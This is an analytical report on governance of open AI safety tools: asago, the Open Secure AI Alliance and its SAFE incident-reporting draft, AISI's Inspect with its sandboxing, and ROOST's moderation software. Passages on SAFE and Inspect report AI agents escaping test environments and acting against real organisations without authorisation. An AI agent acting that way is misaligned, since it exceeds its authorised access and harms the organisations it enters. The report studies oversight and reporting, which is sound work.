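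Finally, asago would write the chosen control as configuration files for Kubernetes, or for Terraform and Ansible, two tools that set up computers automatically. An auditor could then trace the running control back to the failed test, the risk and the clause.

A wrong match at the start could undermine all of this without anyone noticing. "Reveal customer records" also resembles a different privacy risk, that of a model repeating personal data from its training material. If the mapper chose that entry, the scenario generator would write questions designed to draw memorised names and addresses out of the model. The agent would pass all 200 because the shop's orders were never in the training data, so the recommender would have nothing to fix. A complete audit trail would link the clause to a risk, a test and a pass, even though the agent was still disclosing other people's addresses.

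An audit trail records that the software connected a clause to a risk, but not whether the connection was right. An unbroken trail may even discourage a reviewer from looking further. In the manual routine, the person reading the policy might have asked "reveal to whom?", since customers should be able to hear about their own orders. The shop would soon get complaints if the mapper read the clause too broadly and the agent refused to give customers their own delivery dates, but it would get none about too narrow a reading until a record leaked. The software could also leave the clause untested by classing it as a matter for staff training at the triage step.

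The shop could protect itself by having its privacy officer write a few permitted and forbidden conversations before the mapper runs, and by keeping them as tests whatever the mapper outputs. The project could also measure how often the mapper is wrong. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar check. CSET and MIT researchers piloted a way to map more than 950 AI governance documents to lists of risks and other concepts, first comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six of the documents. Red Hat's founding texts describe no such check on asago's mapper.

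Much of the process was still a plan when Red Hat announced it. The policy mapper's code and worked examples were public, and so was midojo. The scenario generator, the recommender, the deployment step and the full audit trail were part of what Red Hat called an initial architecture that would change. Red Hat's announcement said that each step "will be built to produce" an audit trail, but in the version the Austrian university posted, each step already "produces a complete, continuous audit trail". Red Hat's promise to cut deployment from months to days was also a forecast, because there was no complete process to time.

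### Who controls asago

The clearest part of asago's governance is its licence, Apache 2.0, which NATS also uses. Red Hat also invites people to participate in governance through GitHub, which hosts the code. But Red Hat doesn't say in its announcement who may accept changes, how those people get or lose that right, or what happens if two partners disagree. It also doesn't name a foundation as the project's host or as the owner of the project's name.

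Project Concorde, an apparent forerunner on GitHub, has the same aim and its own policy mapper. The project promises "vendor-neutral orchestration" of safety tools on its page, which also shows three repositories and the words "Coming soon". The promise covers which tools the software will work with, but a project can support every vendor's tools while one vendor makes all its decisions.

Jason McEwen of the Alan Turing Institute said that safe AI needs "neutral governance", and that the institute was joining as a founding partner to help shape the project's direction. Battersby wrote that the best outcome for AI safety is one that no single company controls. The project would have to turn these hopes into rules in a public governance file, of the kind that Chris Aniszczyk of CNCF recommends. For example, the rules could let maintainers from any three partners overrule Red Hat, or stop any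 one employer from employing more than half of the maintainers.

The risk catalogue gives IBM another kind of influence. The mapper can match a clause only to a risk in the catalogue, so whoever edits the catalogue affects what asago can test. If the shop's policy also barred the agent from talking customers out of refunds, and the catalogue had no entry for that, the mapper would have to leave the clause out or put it in the wrong category.

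There are still good reasons to start from IBM's catalogue. According to IBM's *Concepts*, many of the company's business customers have used it to think about the risks in their AI systems. The related software, AI Atlas Nexus, also contains risks from NIST, MIT, the security group OWASP and others, with links between equivalent entries, and organisations can add their own. IBM released the software as open source under an earlier name, and AI Alliance planned to include it in a joint initiative on safety evaluation, though the code was in IBM's own GitHub account. An expert user can therefore correct the catalogue, but a small company that adopts asago because it has no experts will probably use the entries that come with it.

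Red Hat also has a commercial interest. It owns the Ansible trademark and sells OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, so a free tool that produces settings for both could bring it customers. This fits Lerner and Tirole's account of why companies give code away. It isn't a sign of bad faith, and organizations can use Kubernetes without buying anything from Red Hat. But if a partner proposed equally good support for a competitor's platform, Red Hat's maintainers would have a reason to delay it, and there is no published rule that outsiders could hold them to.

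### The Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, a week before asago. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that safety depends on the whole system around a model. That system includes permissions, guardrails, logs and the harness, the software that gives a model context and tools and carries out its actions. The alliance wants these parts to be open so that defenders can inspect and adapt them.

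Among the members, NVIDIA published NOOA, a research framework meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI agents to find software bugs and prove they are real. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let a computer check an agent's identity before giving it access. IBM and Red Hat offered digitally signed fixes for open source software. Hugging Face listed Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without letting hidden code run, but it had offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation. The alliance was therefore mostly coordinating work that belonged to others, and giving it a neutral host would not by itself give anyone else control of NOOA or MDASH.

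NVIDIA also used the launch to ask lawmakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It opposed blanket restrictions on the most capable open systems, but conceded that people can misuse open models and said that the world needs closed ones too. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position, since more organisations running their own models means more customers for its chips. A company that wanted to help build an open guardrail but favoured limits on open weights would also have had to endorse NVIDIA's opposition to blanket restrictions.

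### What the Hugging Face intrusion supports

NVIDIA's main example was an intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), its staff wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models through the providers' online services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the guardrails, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests.

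The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also stayed inside the company.

Other members of the alliance have credited open-weight models with a larger role in the episode than Hugging Face did. NVIDIA wrote that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the intruder's actions "and contain the intrusion". Red Hat claimed that open-weight models drove the "actual mitigations and protections". Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis and describes the repairs separately, saying that staff closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It adds that the episode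 "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and says that it was sharing its experience with the providers. It advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it.

The episode is decent evidence for open weights but much weaker evidence for open tools. Hugging Face needed a model it could run without a provider's permission, and downloadable weights were enough for that. Hugging Face doesn't say whether the software around the model was open source. Shared governance played no part, since one company developed GLM-5.2. Publishing the commercial guardrails' code would hardly have helped, because the providers would still have been running them. Hugging Face could have read the rule that blocked its requests but not changed it. Defenders can change the rules of an open guardrail only if they run it themselves.

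Closed models might have worked under different terms. A provider could have solved the problem of refusals by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them, but the log would still have gone to an outside company unless customers could also run the model on their own machines. Nobody compared these options during the incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its choice doesn't prove that the alternatives would have failed. CrowdStrike, a security company that is also a member, compared different harnesses, and its results are more relevant to the alliance's claim that the software around a model matters.

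### Members and absentees

The alliance grew very quickly and then seems to have stopped growing. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported more than 120 members on 4 August, eight days after the launch. In late October, NVIDIA's list had 122 names, including NVIDIA. NVIDIA called all of them inaugural partners, although some, such as the French AI company Mistral, had joined after the launch. Recruitment may have slowed, or NVIDIA may have stopped updating the list after it handed the alliance over.

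Nearly all the names on the list are companies. Exceptions include Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI, but there are no universities or government bodies. asago has about a tenth as many participants, and half of its partners are research organisations. This difference affects who is likely to argue for users who don't buy security products, such as those whose data an agent might leak.

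OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are missing from the list. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) appeared the day after the launch. Only Anthropic's reason is on record. Besides his worry about open-weight models as weapons, Dario Amodei argued for mandatory safety testing of all AI models, according to The Stack. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have explained their absence in public. Google is indirectly linked to the alliance through Wiz, a cloud security company on NVIDIA's list that Google agreed to buy in 2025.

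Anthropic is not in the alliance, but it does joint security work elsewhere. According to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which publishes security guidance, Anthropic's Akila Srinivasan and IBM's J.R. Rao lead the coalition's technical steering committee. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic objected to the alliance's position on open weights rather than to cooperation with competitors. It might have joined a body that worked only on harnesses and incident reports.

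### A neutral home without published rules

NVIDIA's launch text describes a mission, the partners and their contributions. It includes no charter and no provision for a board, a technical committee, fees or the removal of a member. Alan Shimel, founder of the news site Techstrong, wrote at the time that "the whole undertaking needs one neutral home", according to Vaughan-Nichols.

The alternative was to divide the work among existing foundations, which already have rules, staff and money. For instance, CNCF could have taken the software for running agents, and the Open Source Security Foundation could have taken software supply chain security. But each foundation has its own board and priorities, and nobody would have been responsible for making the pieces work together. Putting the work in a single organization solves that problem but gives one board more power, which makes that board's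 rules more important.

The Linux Foundation took over the alliance on 2 September. The foundation had been a partner from the first day, and Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the change as formalising a role it already had. The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a press release on 14 September. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that they needn't worry about NVIDIA controlling the result.

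At the time of the handover, the Open Secure AI Alliance website directed applicants to the Linux Foundation's enrolment system. It also carried the foundation's copyright notice and linked to its trademark policy, which suggests that the foundation had also acquired the alliance's name. The site described the alliance's views on open AI but did not set out a charter, fees, board seats or voting rules.

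The Linux Foundation publishes far more about the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it also hosts, than about the alliance. AAIF lists its cheapest paid tier at $10,000, which lets members take part in general meetings and working groups. The $350,000 tier, which AAIF marks as no longer available, gives "direct input" on which projects to approve. Critics can object to these terms because they are public. The Linux Foundation may give the alliance a similar structure, but until it publishes one, calling the alliance "neutral" mainly means that NVIDIA is no longer the host.

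### How SAFE would work

The alliance's most detailed proposal is SAFE. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted it and opened it for public comment on 4 August. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that they did so after AI agents escaped from controlled security tests and entered other companies' real systems. The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, and would let government agencies join as "non-controlling observers".

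Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered another organisation's system without permission or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorisation. Members would have to report even if they had believed their agent was in a simulation, which fits the incidents behind the proposal.

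Suppose a member's purchasing agent finds an old password and uses it to open a supplier's customer database on Monday 1 March 2027, and the member notices the same day. The member must preserve the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. It must also tell the supplier as soon as possible. If there is a credible chance that customer data has leaked, the customers should hear by Thursday, under the 72-hour deadline that Cybersecurity Dive reports. The member must send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, by Friday. A preliminary public report is due within 30 days, by 31 March, and an update on repairs within 90 days, by 30 May. These dates assume that each deadline runs from the day the member notices the incident.

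SAFE would then compare the report with others. Reviewers would examine the model and its guardrails, tools, monitoring and human operators. If several members had left old passwords where agents could find them, SAFE could publish a test for the problem, a rule for detecting it and an example of safer settings. The Linux Foundation intends this guidance for the whole industry, and the process would treat open and proprietary systems alike. Companies that reported nothing could use the guidance without taking on the legal risk that members would face by reporting.

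Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. NASA's system collects voluntary, confidential accounts from pilots and others, mainly of hazards and near misses. Flight recorders serve a separate system, accident investigation, in which investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence. SAFE would ask for evidence as detailed as an accident investigator's and promise confidentiality like NASA's, but neither the request nor the promise would have legal backing.

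*Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, similarly criticises SAFE by comparing it with aviation reporting. NASA holds the aviation reports, so the regulator that can punish pilots never has them. NASA also removes names before adding reports to the database, and people who make qualifying reports are protected from penalties. SAFE has no independent body to hold its reports and offers no legal protection. Someone suing a member could demand evidence the member had kept for SAFE, and TinyFish expects companies to act with that in mind. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but he was describing reactions to a draft, and companies' lawyers may advise differently after a serious leak.

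Legal protection would also have drawbacks. A supplier whose database an agent has opened may need to sue to recover its losses, and the draft doesn't limit that right. A private alliance couldn't take it away, since only lawmakers can grant immunity. Lawmakers could choose a narrower protection, such as keeping the report to SAFE out of court while leaving the original logs available to the victim.

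### Confidential reports and public accountability

Some secrecy is necessary because a first report may contain working credentials or describe an unfixed weakness, and publishing it would invite further attacks. Companies will also say more about their own mistakes to a small group of reviewers than to the press. If confidentiality leads companies to share reports they would otherwise keep to themselves, the public may be safer even though it sees less of each case.

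The draft leaves too much discretion to the company that had the incident. Axios reports that the 30-day public report is due "when appropriate", and Cybersecurity Dive reports that security, legal and investigative constraints may limit it. A company can usually find a legal constraint. If companies used these exceptions freely, the public would mostly see general guidance that doesn't name a product. That would help an engineer set up a new agent, but a hospital deciding whether to keep using a particular agent needs to know whether that agent has already broken into something.

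SAFE's founding document also says that the coalition should focus on shared learning, not blame or enforcement. SAFE would help outsiders learn why failures happen, but it would not provide accountability in the strict sense, because it would offer injured people no remedy. It could go further without exposing anyone's passwords. It could publish how many reports each member had filed and how many deadlines it had missed, require a written reason whenever a member withheld a public report, and name the product once the repair was available. Raw report counts would need careful interpretation, because a member with many reports may simply be more honest than the others.

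Much would depend on who reviews the reports. The Linux Foundation says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings, and the draft calls for independent governance. A panel of competing vendors would prevent control by a single vendor, but its members might still share an interest in mild wording about faults found in all their products. Reviewers from universities or consumer groups would have less reason to soften the wording, but someone would have to pay them, and the alliance has published no budget.

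Cybersecurity Dive questions how widely companies will adopt the guidelines, because OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the alliance. It reports that the models that recently escaped from tests and hacked other companies were theirs, and that OpenAI's hacked Hugging Face, among others. Hugging Face helped draft the guidelines, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not committed to reporting future incidents. SAFE could still accept both as participants even if they never joined the alliance, which may be the most useful result of its neutral status.

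### Comparison with the AI Alliance

The AI Alliance has published a fuller account of its structure than either of the newer coalitions has. The boards of its charity and its trade association decide financial and legal matters. A steering committee advises on strategy, and project leaders make daily decisions. The boards or their delegates must approve the arrival or departure of any project that the alliance manages or supports. Every project must disclose who leads it, how it makes decisions, and where its code, data and funding come from.

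| | asago | Open Secure AI Alliance | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No foundation named; Red Hat leads | Linux Foundation, since 2 September 2026 | Its own charity and trade association |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | No common licence announced | Apache 2.0 for code and model weights in the projects it manages |
| Decisions on code | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated at the handover | Project leaders |
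| Budget and strategy | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated at the handover | Two boards, with advice from a steering committee |
| Fees and voting rules | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated at the handover | Not in its published summary |

To become a member of the AI Alliance, an organisation must commit to being an "anchor sponsor" of a major part of the programme, so a voice in overall governance goes to those that can pay for it. According to the AI Alliance, the trade association's board began with four named or reserved seats. Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta were co-chairs, and the other two directors came from the software companies Aitomatic and ServiceNow. AI Alliance's *Leadership* also lists Annunziata as chairman of the charity's board. The published summary doesn't explain how the alliance chooses or removes directors.

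IBM chairs boards at the AI Alliance, is a partner in the Open Secure AI Alliance, and takes part in asago through its research arm, its subsidiary Red Hat and its risk catalogue. No document suggests that it has misused any of these positions. But if asago's partners disagreed with Red Hat over the catalogue, IBM's board positions would make the AI Alliance an awkward choice of impartial arbiter.

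The AI Alliance tells participants never to bring confidential information into its projects or discussions, partly because competitors who exchange it may break competition law. SAFE can't follow that rule because its work depends on confidential reports. It will need to separate the people who read the reports from the companies that compete with whoever sent them. Otherwise a vendor on the review panel could learn about a rival's customers and security failures months before the public did.

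Even a complete charter would not settle the main questions about capture. NVIDIA could give up every special right in the alliance and still employ most of the people who do the alliance's work. A list of 122 partners doesn't show whether a company has assigned ten engineers or only lent its logo, and the AI Alliance's disclosure rules don't show whether its projects follow them. Outsiders would need records of decisions. For asago, an early sign of independence from IBM would be a change to the risk catalogue that the other partners adopted over IBM's opposition.

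## Shared tools in daily use

Inspect and the moderation software ROOST maintains already have outside users, several of whom have described what changed when they switched. The UK government built Inspect to test AI models. Online platforms use ROOST's two main programs, Osprey and Coop, against spam, abuse and child exploitation. Most of the published figures come from the tools' makers.

### One question in Inspect

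AISI released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The AI Security Institute's documentation, *Inspect*, explains the framework with a small example that uses the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

The test starts with a dataset, a table that pairs each question with a target, usually the correct answer. In one story, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry".

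Solvers are the steps that lead from the question to a final answer. In the example, the first of three solvers adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the model the question and collects its reply, and the third prompts the model to criticise its reply and try again. In a harder test, the solver could be a complete agent that uses tools over many turns.

A scorer then compares the answer with the target. The example uses a model to judge whether the two agree, because a search for the word "pantry" would also give a mark to "in the bucket, because she doesn't know it's in the pantry". Inspect combines the marks for all the questions into an overall score.

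This test needs no sandbox (an isolated computing environment) because the model only writes text. When a model writes and runs programs, a tester can confine them to a sandbox, but this protects outsiders only if the tester sets it up to do so. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access for a hacking test, and in 10 of 122 runs they acted against real people or organisations without authorisation, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI has since restricted internet access and started to monitor runs as they happen, as described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

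Finally, Inspect saves a log of the run, by default in a folder on the tester's computer. The log contains the questions, the model's replies and the scores. For an agent, it also records which tools the agent called and what they returned.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 87% on this test and publishes the log. A reader who opens the story about Hannah will notice that she moved the sweater herself, so she has no false belief about where it is. Only a question about Noah would test whether the model recognizes a false belief. The documentation's other sample question is about where some boots were at the beginning of the story, which tests memory. Such questions are useful controls, because a model that always named the object's first location would get Hannah's wrong. But if most of the dataset consisted of them, a score of 87% would be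 weak evidence that the model understands false beliefs.

The reader could also see that the model had a chance to correct itself, which makes its score hard to compare with one from a test without that step. They could check for mistakes in the replies that the grading model accepted. The example's code doesn't specify which model does the grading, so the reader would naturally look for that in the log.

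If the developer publishes only the score, an outsider can't check any of this. Someone who has the code and the questions can rerun the test if the model is still available, but a different result wouldn't explain the first one. If the questions are private too, the outsider has to trust the developer. Inspect's licence doesn't oblige anyone to publish a log, and developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold one. For example, the transcript of a model passing a test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon.

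A published log doesn't show unpublished runs, so a developer could run the test five times and publish only the best one. It also can't show whether the model saw the questions during training.

Logs of long agent runs are also too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines an evaluation of AI agents doing AI research. The evaluation generated almost 13 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. That is roughly ten million words, which would take a person about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The paper's software, also called Transect, uses language models to label what the agents were doing at each stage, and links each label to the passage it is based on. The labels showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational tasks and on writing a paper, and little on developing hypotheses, which a final score would not have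 shown.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that using models to interpret transcripts gives reviewers a lot of freedom. Two honest reviewers could choose different labels or judging models and reach different conclusions from the same log. Transect keeps the labels and task description in a reusable file, so a second reviewer can at least repeat the first one's analysis. AISI has also released the software as open source.

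### Who uses Inspect

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it announced in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) that it would build all new tests on that framework instead. It wanted to stop duplicating work on problems that every evaluator faces, such as secure sandboxes. It had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests into the formats its partners used.

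Apollo had built its own tool, which supports the premise of those who favour shared tools that organisations would otherwise build overlapping ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo said that Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. This estimate covers the work Apollo avoided, but not the work of moving old tests to Inspect or contributing to it.

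METR, another non-profit evaluator, depends on Inspect even more heavily. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR calls it "absolutely central" to the organisation's evaluations. METR has built an open source platform on top of Inspect to run tests on rented computers, and it contributes code to Inspect. A change that broke Inspect would therefore disrupt METR's work, although METR has the expertise to maintain an older version.

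The evidence about governments and AI companies is thinner. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but doesn't name them. In late 2024, AISI counted more than 50 contributors to the code, including other governments' safety institutes and leading AI companies. By June 2026 there were more than 240. These figures show wide interest, but one small correction makes someone a contributor, and a company whose engineer fixed a bug may still use its own framework to decide whether to release a model.

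In June 2026, AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that an evaluator needs around Inspect. It has five parts, which AISI calls layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing tests that others can repeat and that work across different companies' models |
| Isolate | Matching the strength of the sandbox to the danger of the test |
| Connect | Managing requests to the companies that run the models, with records for audit and limits on cost |
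| Run | The researchers' computers, data and software |
| Scale | Running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers |

AISI hopes that other organisations will use the Playbook to build their own evaluation platforms. The Playbook links to open source code only "where it exists", so an organisation may have to write the rest from AISI's description. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that AISI showed the Playbook to a network of other governments' institutes in Seoul in July. The network's members include the United States, Japan, France and Kenya, and they also run joint tests. AISI doesn't say how many of them have used the Playbook.

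### A government as host

The UK government owns the GitHub account that holds the official version of Inspect, so it decides who may accept changes. Neither Inspect's main documentation page nor the Playbook announcement lists who currently has that right.

Much of the expertise has moved outside the government. J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, was an engineer at the institute when he described the project in 2024. He wrote in *Case Study* that the open licence was meant to build trust and encourage participation. He is now a founder at Meridian Labs, the non-profit that took over Petri. Meridian also maintains Inspect Scout, a program for analysing transcripts, and AISI built Transect on top of it with Meridian's support. AISI owns the central framework but relies on Meridian for some of the software around it. If the government stopped funding Inspect, Meridian could continue from a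 copy under the MIT licence, but it would need money, and METR and the other users would have to agree to follow the new version.

The government has already changed the institute's priorities once. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and serious crime. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some users of Inspect might reasonably have worried that the tool would change too.

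There is little sign that the institute's change of name and focus affected Inspect. The tool had an MIT licence in 2024 and still had one in the version released on 26 September 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). It remains a general framework, so researchers can still write and run their own dataset and scorer to test a model for bias. The change of focus was also smaller in practice than one might expect from the new name. In 2024, Allaire already listed the institute's main concerns as cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and the autonomy of AI systems. Three months before the renaming, Apollo praised Inspect's sandboxes, which matter most for tests of hacking and autonomous agents.

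A host can still influence a tool by choosing which work to fund. If AISI's staff get requests for both a better hacking environment and a better way to measure bias across languages, they now have a reason to prioritize the hacking environment. Users who care about the bias measurement can write it themselves, but they have no say in AISI's budget.

Inspect is vendor-neutral in the usual sense, because no company controls the official version. It works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and many others, and testers can switch between them by changing one setting. The institute depends on companies more than the code does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the goodwill of the leading labs. A lab that disliked a report could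 refuse the institute early access to its next model.

That threat is more likely to affect which results AISI publishes than how Inspect works. If AISI changed the public code to favour one company's models, METR or a rival lab could find the change and reverse it in their own copies. If AISI softened a report or left out a test, outsiders would have no code to compare. A state host therefore guards well against one vendor controlling a shared tool, but it leaves the tool's priorities to ministers and does not guarantee the host's independence when it uses the tool to judge companies.

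### How Osprey and Coop work

Osprey began as in-house safety software at Discord, a chat company. Miller and Ayu explain in *Osprey* that Discord released it with ROOST because most platforms face similar problems and many build their own tools from scratch. Osprey works on events, which are single actions such as creating an account, posting a message or changing a display name. It checks each event against human-written rules, then outputs a verdict and any effects, such as a label on the account.

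The social network Bluesky uses one such rule against accounts that advertise T-shirts. ROOST (2026) describes it as about 20 lines long. The rule flags new accounts that are in a country on a list called "high_risk_countries" and use a web domain known for spam. Suppose someone in a listed country opens an account and an hour later posts a link to one of these domains. Osprey receives the post from Bluesky's stream of public activity, finds that all the conditions are met and labels the account a spammer. It then sends the result to a program on Bluesky's servers, which acts on it in Bluesky's moderation system.

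The rule is easy to read, so it's easy to see that it misses an otherwise identical account in a country that isn't on the list. Analysts at Bluesky can read and change the list, but the people it affects may never learn that their country counted against them.

Coop handles cases that need human review. According to ROOST's *User Guide*, Coop's rules compare each item with signals, such as a list of known scam phrases or a score from an AI classifier. Coop then either acts automatically or sends the item to a queue, where a reviewer sees it with some context and makes a decision, which Coop records. A platform can give its own analysts and outside moderators different permissions, and can require reviewers to name the policy a user broke before acting.

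Coop treats suspected child abuse differently. If it flags an image, it finds the account that posted it and checks whether that account already has an open case. It then collects all the images and videos the user has posted into a single case, according to ROOST. If the reviewer confirms the abuse, the platform sends one report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports, instead of one for each image. This gives investigators more context. However, a false alarm can expose every photo an innocent user has posted to a reviewer, so it is important that the detector is accurate.

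Osprey and Coop were still separate when the non-profit ROOST released the first full version of Coop in June 2026. In *Coop 1.0*, ROOST said it wanted Coop's reviewers to see what Osprey had flagged, and their decisions to inform Osprey's rules.

### Bluesky and Kyodo

ROOST has published detailed accounts of two deployments, at Bluesky and Kyodo. Bluesky had about 39 million users in September 2025. Kyodo, a messaging platform, is much smaller. Its users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). All the figures in the table come from ROOST, which wants other platforms to adopt its software.

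| | Bluesky, using Osprey | Kyodo, using Coop |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Over 45 million events a day | About 5,600 cases in one week |
| Action taken | Over 100,000 enforcement actions a day | 19 reports to NCMEC in under two weeks |
| Rules or staff | 22 new rules a month, up from 13 | Six reviewers |
| Cost | More than $70,000 a year saved on data storage, a cut of about 70% | $260 a month, 60% less than alternatives |
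| Harm to users before and after | Not given | Not given |

A host on Bluesky's podcast, *Off Protocol Episode 9*, confirmed that the company uses ROOST's tools. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* quotes Bluesky's head of trust and safety on how quickly engineers installed Osprey, and an unnamed member of the safety engineering team who reported no stability problems. Osprey can almost certainly run on a large platform, particularly since Discord uses it for far more events than Bluesky does.

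Before the switch, Bluesky's analysts had to ask an engineer to write each rule change into the code of AutoMod, the company's previous system, and they used outside vendors' software for investigations. With Osprey, an analyst can search for a suspicious internet address and write the rule in the same program. This probably explains part of the rise from 13 rules a month to 22. But Bluesky's user base more than doubled in the ten months to September 2025, so there was also more abuse to write rules about. The storage savings imply that Bluesky had been paying about $100,000 a year for storage. ROOST's estimate covers only storage, not the engineers' time needed to install and run Osprey.

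ROOST doesn't report how many of the 100,000 daily actions were mistakes. If 1% were, Osprey would take 1,000 wrong actions every day. The total includes actions against both spammers and innocent people, so a new rule can raise it by catching more of either.

Kyodo is closer to the small platform that supporters of shared tools have in mind. It had built its own review system, which had no queues and could group reports only by user, and its backlog was growing. Kyodo moved to Coop in a few days, though incomplete documentation made the move harder. ROOST's volunteers helped it reduce storage and find errors, and Kyodo's chief executive said they fixed one problem within two days. The software is free, so the $260 pays for rented computers.

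Coop closed 99 of the 5,600 cases automatically because they matched known chatbots. If the six reviewers handled all the others and each worked 40 hours, they had about two and a half minutes per case. That may be plenty for spam but too little for a threat. ROOST doesn't say how many cases were spam or threats, or whether other rules also closed some cases.

ROOST also writes that Kyodo caught 19 threats to child safety that would otherwise have gone undetected. Those 19 reports are the closest thing to a safety outcome in either account. But Kyodo's chief executive says in the same article that the company previously had to file each report to NCMEC by hand, which means it was already finding some cases. The article doesn't give the number of earlier reports, so readers can't tell how many of the 19 would have been missed before. It also doesn't say what happened after NCMEC received them.

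Another claim became broader when ROOST repeated it. In June 2026, ROOST said that an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users expected Coop to cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), published in November, described a cut of about 95% in "the safety team's costs", which would normally include salaries. The first version is more plausible, but outsiders cannot check either while the organisation remains anonymous.

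The total number of users is also uncertain. A copy of Coop's project page names three organisations that run it in production: Kyodo, the software company Notion, and Musubi, which ROOST lists as a seller of a hosted version. ROOST acknowledges that others may use Coop without telling it. By mid-September 2026, the project's statistics showed 2,057 distinct downloaders of the code but 942 distinct visitors to the page, which suggests that automated systems made many of the downloads. Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* gives a much larger figure of more than 360 million users on platforms that use open source safety tools. That figure counts everyone with an account, including people whom Osprey or Coop has never affected.

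### ROOST's funders and board

ROOST launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Its president, Camille François, also led the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, which argued for shared safety tools. In her launch letter, *Launching ROOST*, she names Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox as the founding companies. The other founding partners are philanthropic, including the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and organisations funded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. She doesn't say how much each partner gave, so readers can't tell whether ROOST could survive the loss of its largest donor.

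François writes that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization". Unlike the Agentic AI Foundation, it doesn't sell board seats. But its partners have influence in other ways. Roblox received a co-chair position on the technical advisory committee at launch. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, the founding partners also agreed to use the tools and contribute code, so they are likely to have opinions about what ROOST builds next.

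ROOST announced its first seven board members in December 2025. François wrote in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* that the board would keep the organisation independent. One member, Vincent Courson, works at Google, and another, Megan Smith, was a vice-president there. The launch letter lists Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, among the people at Project Liberty Institute, a founding partner. Mark Surman is president of Mozilla, which gave the project early funding. Jamil Jaffer is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in safety technology. The others are Angela Lungati, who runs the open source non-profit Ushahidi, and Niki Christoff, a communications specialist. ROOST has since added three members, including Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate.

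No company has a majority on this board, and several members have spent their careers on public-interest technology. But the announcement doesn't explain who chooses or removes directors, or whether Courson must leave the room when the board discusses Google. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* shows that the chief operating officer, the head of product and François have all worked at Google too. People with that background bring useful knowledge of how large platforms handle abuse, but they may be slower to notice problems that are obvious to a small platform or its users.

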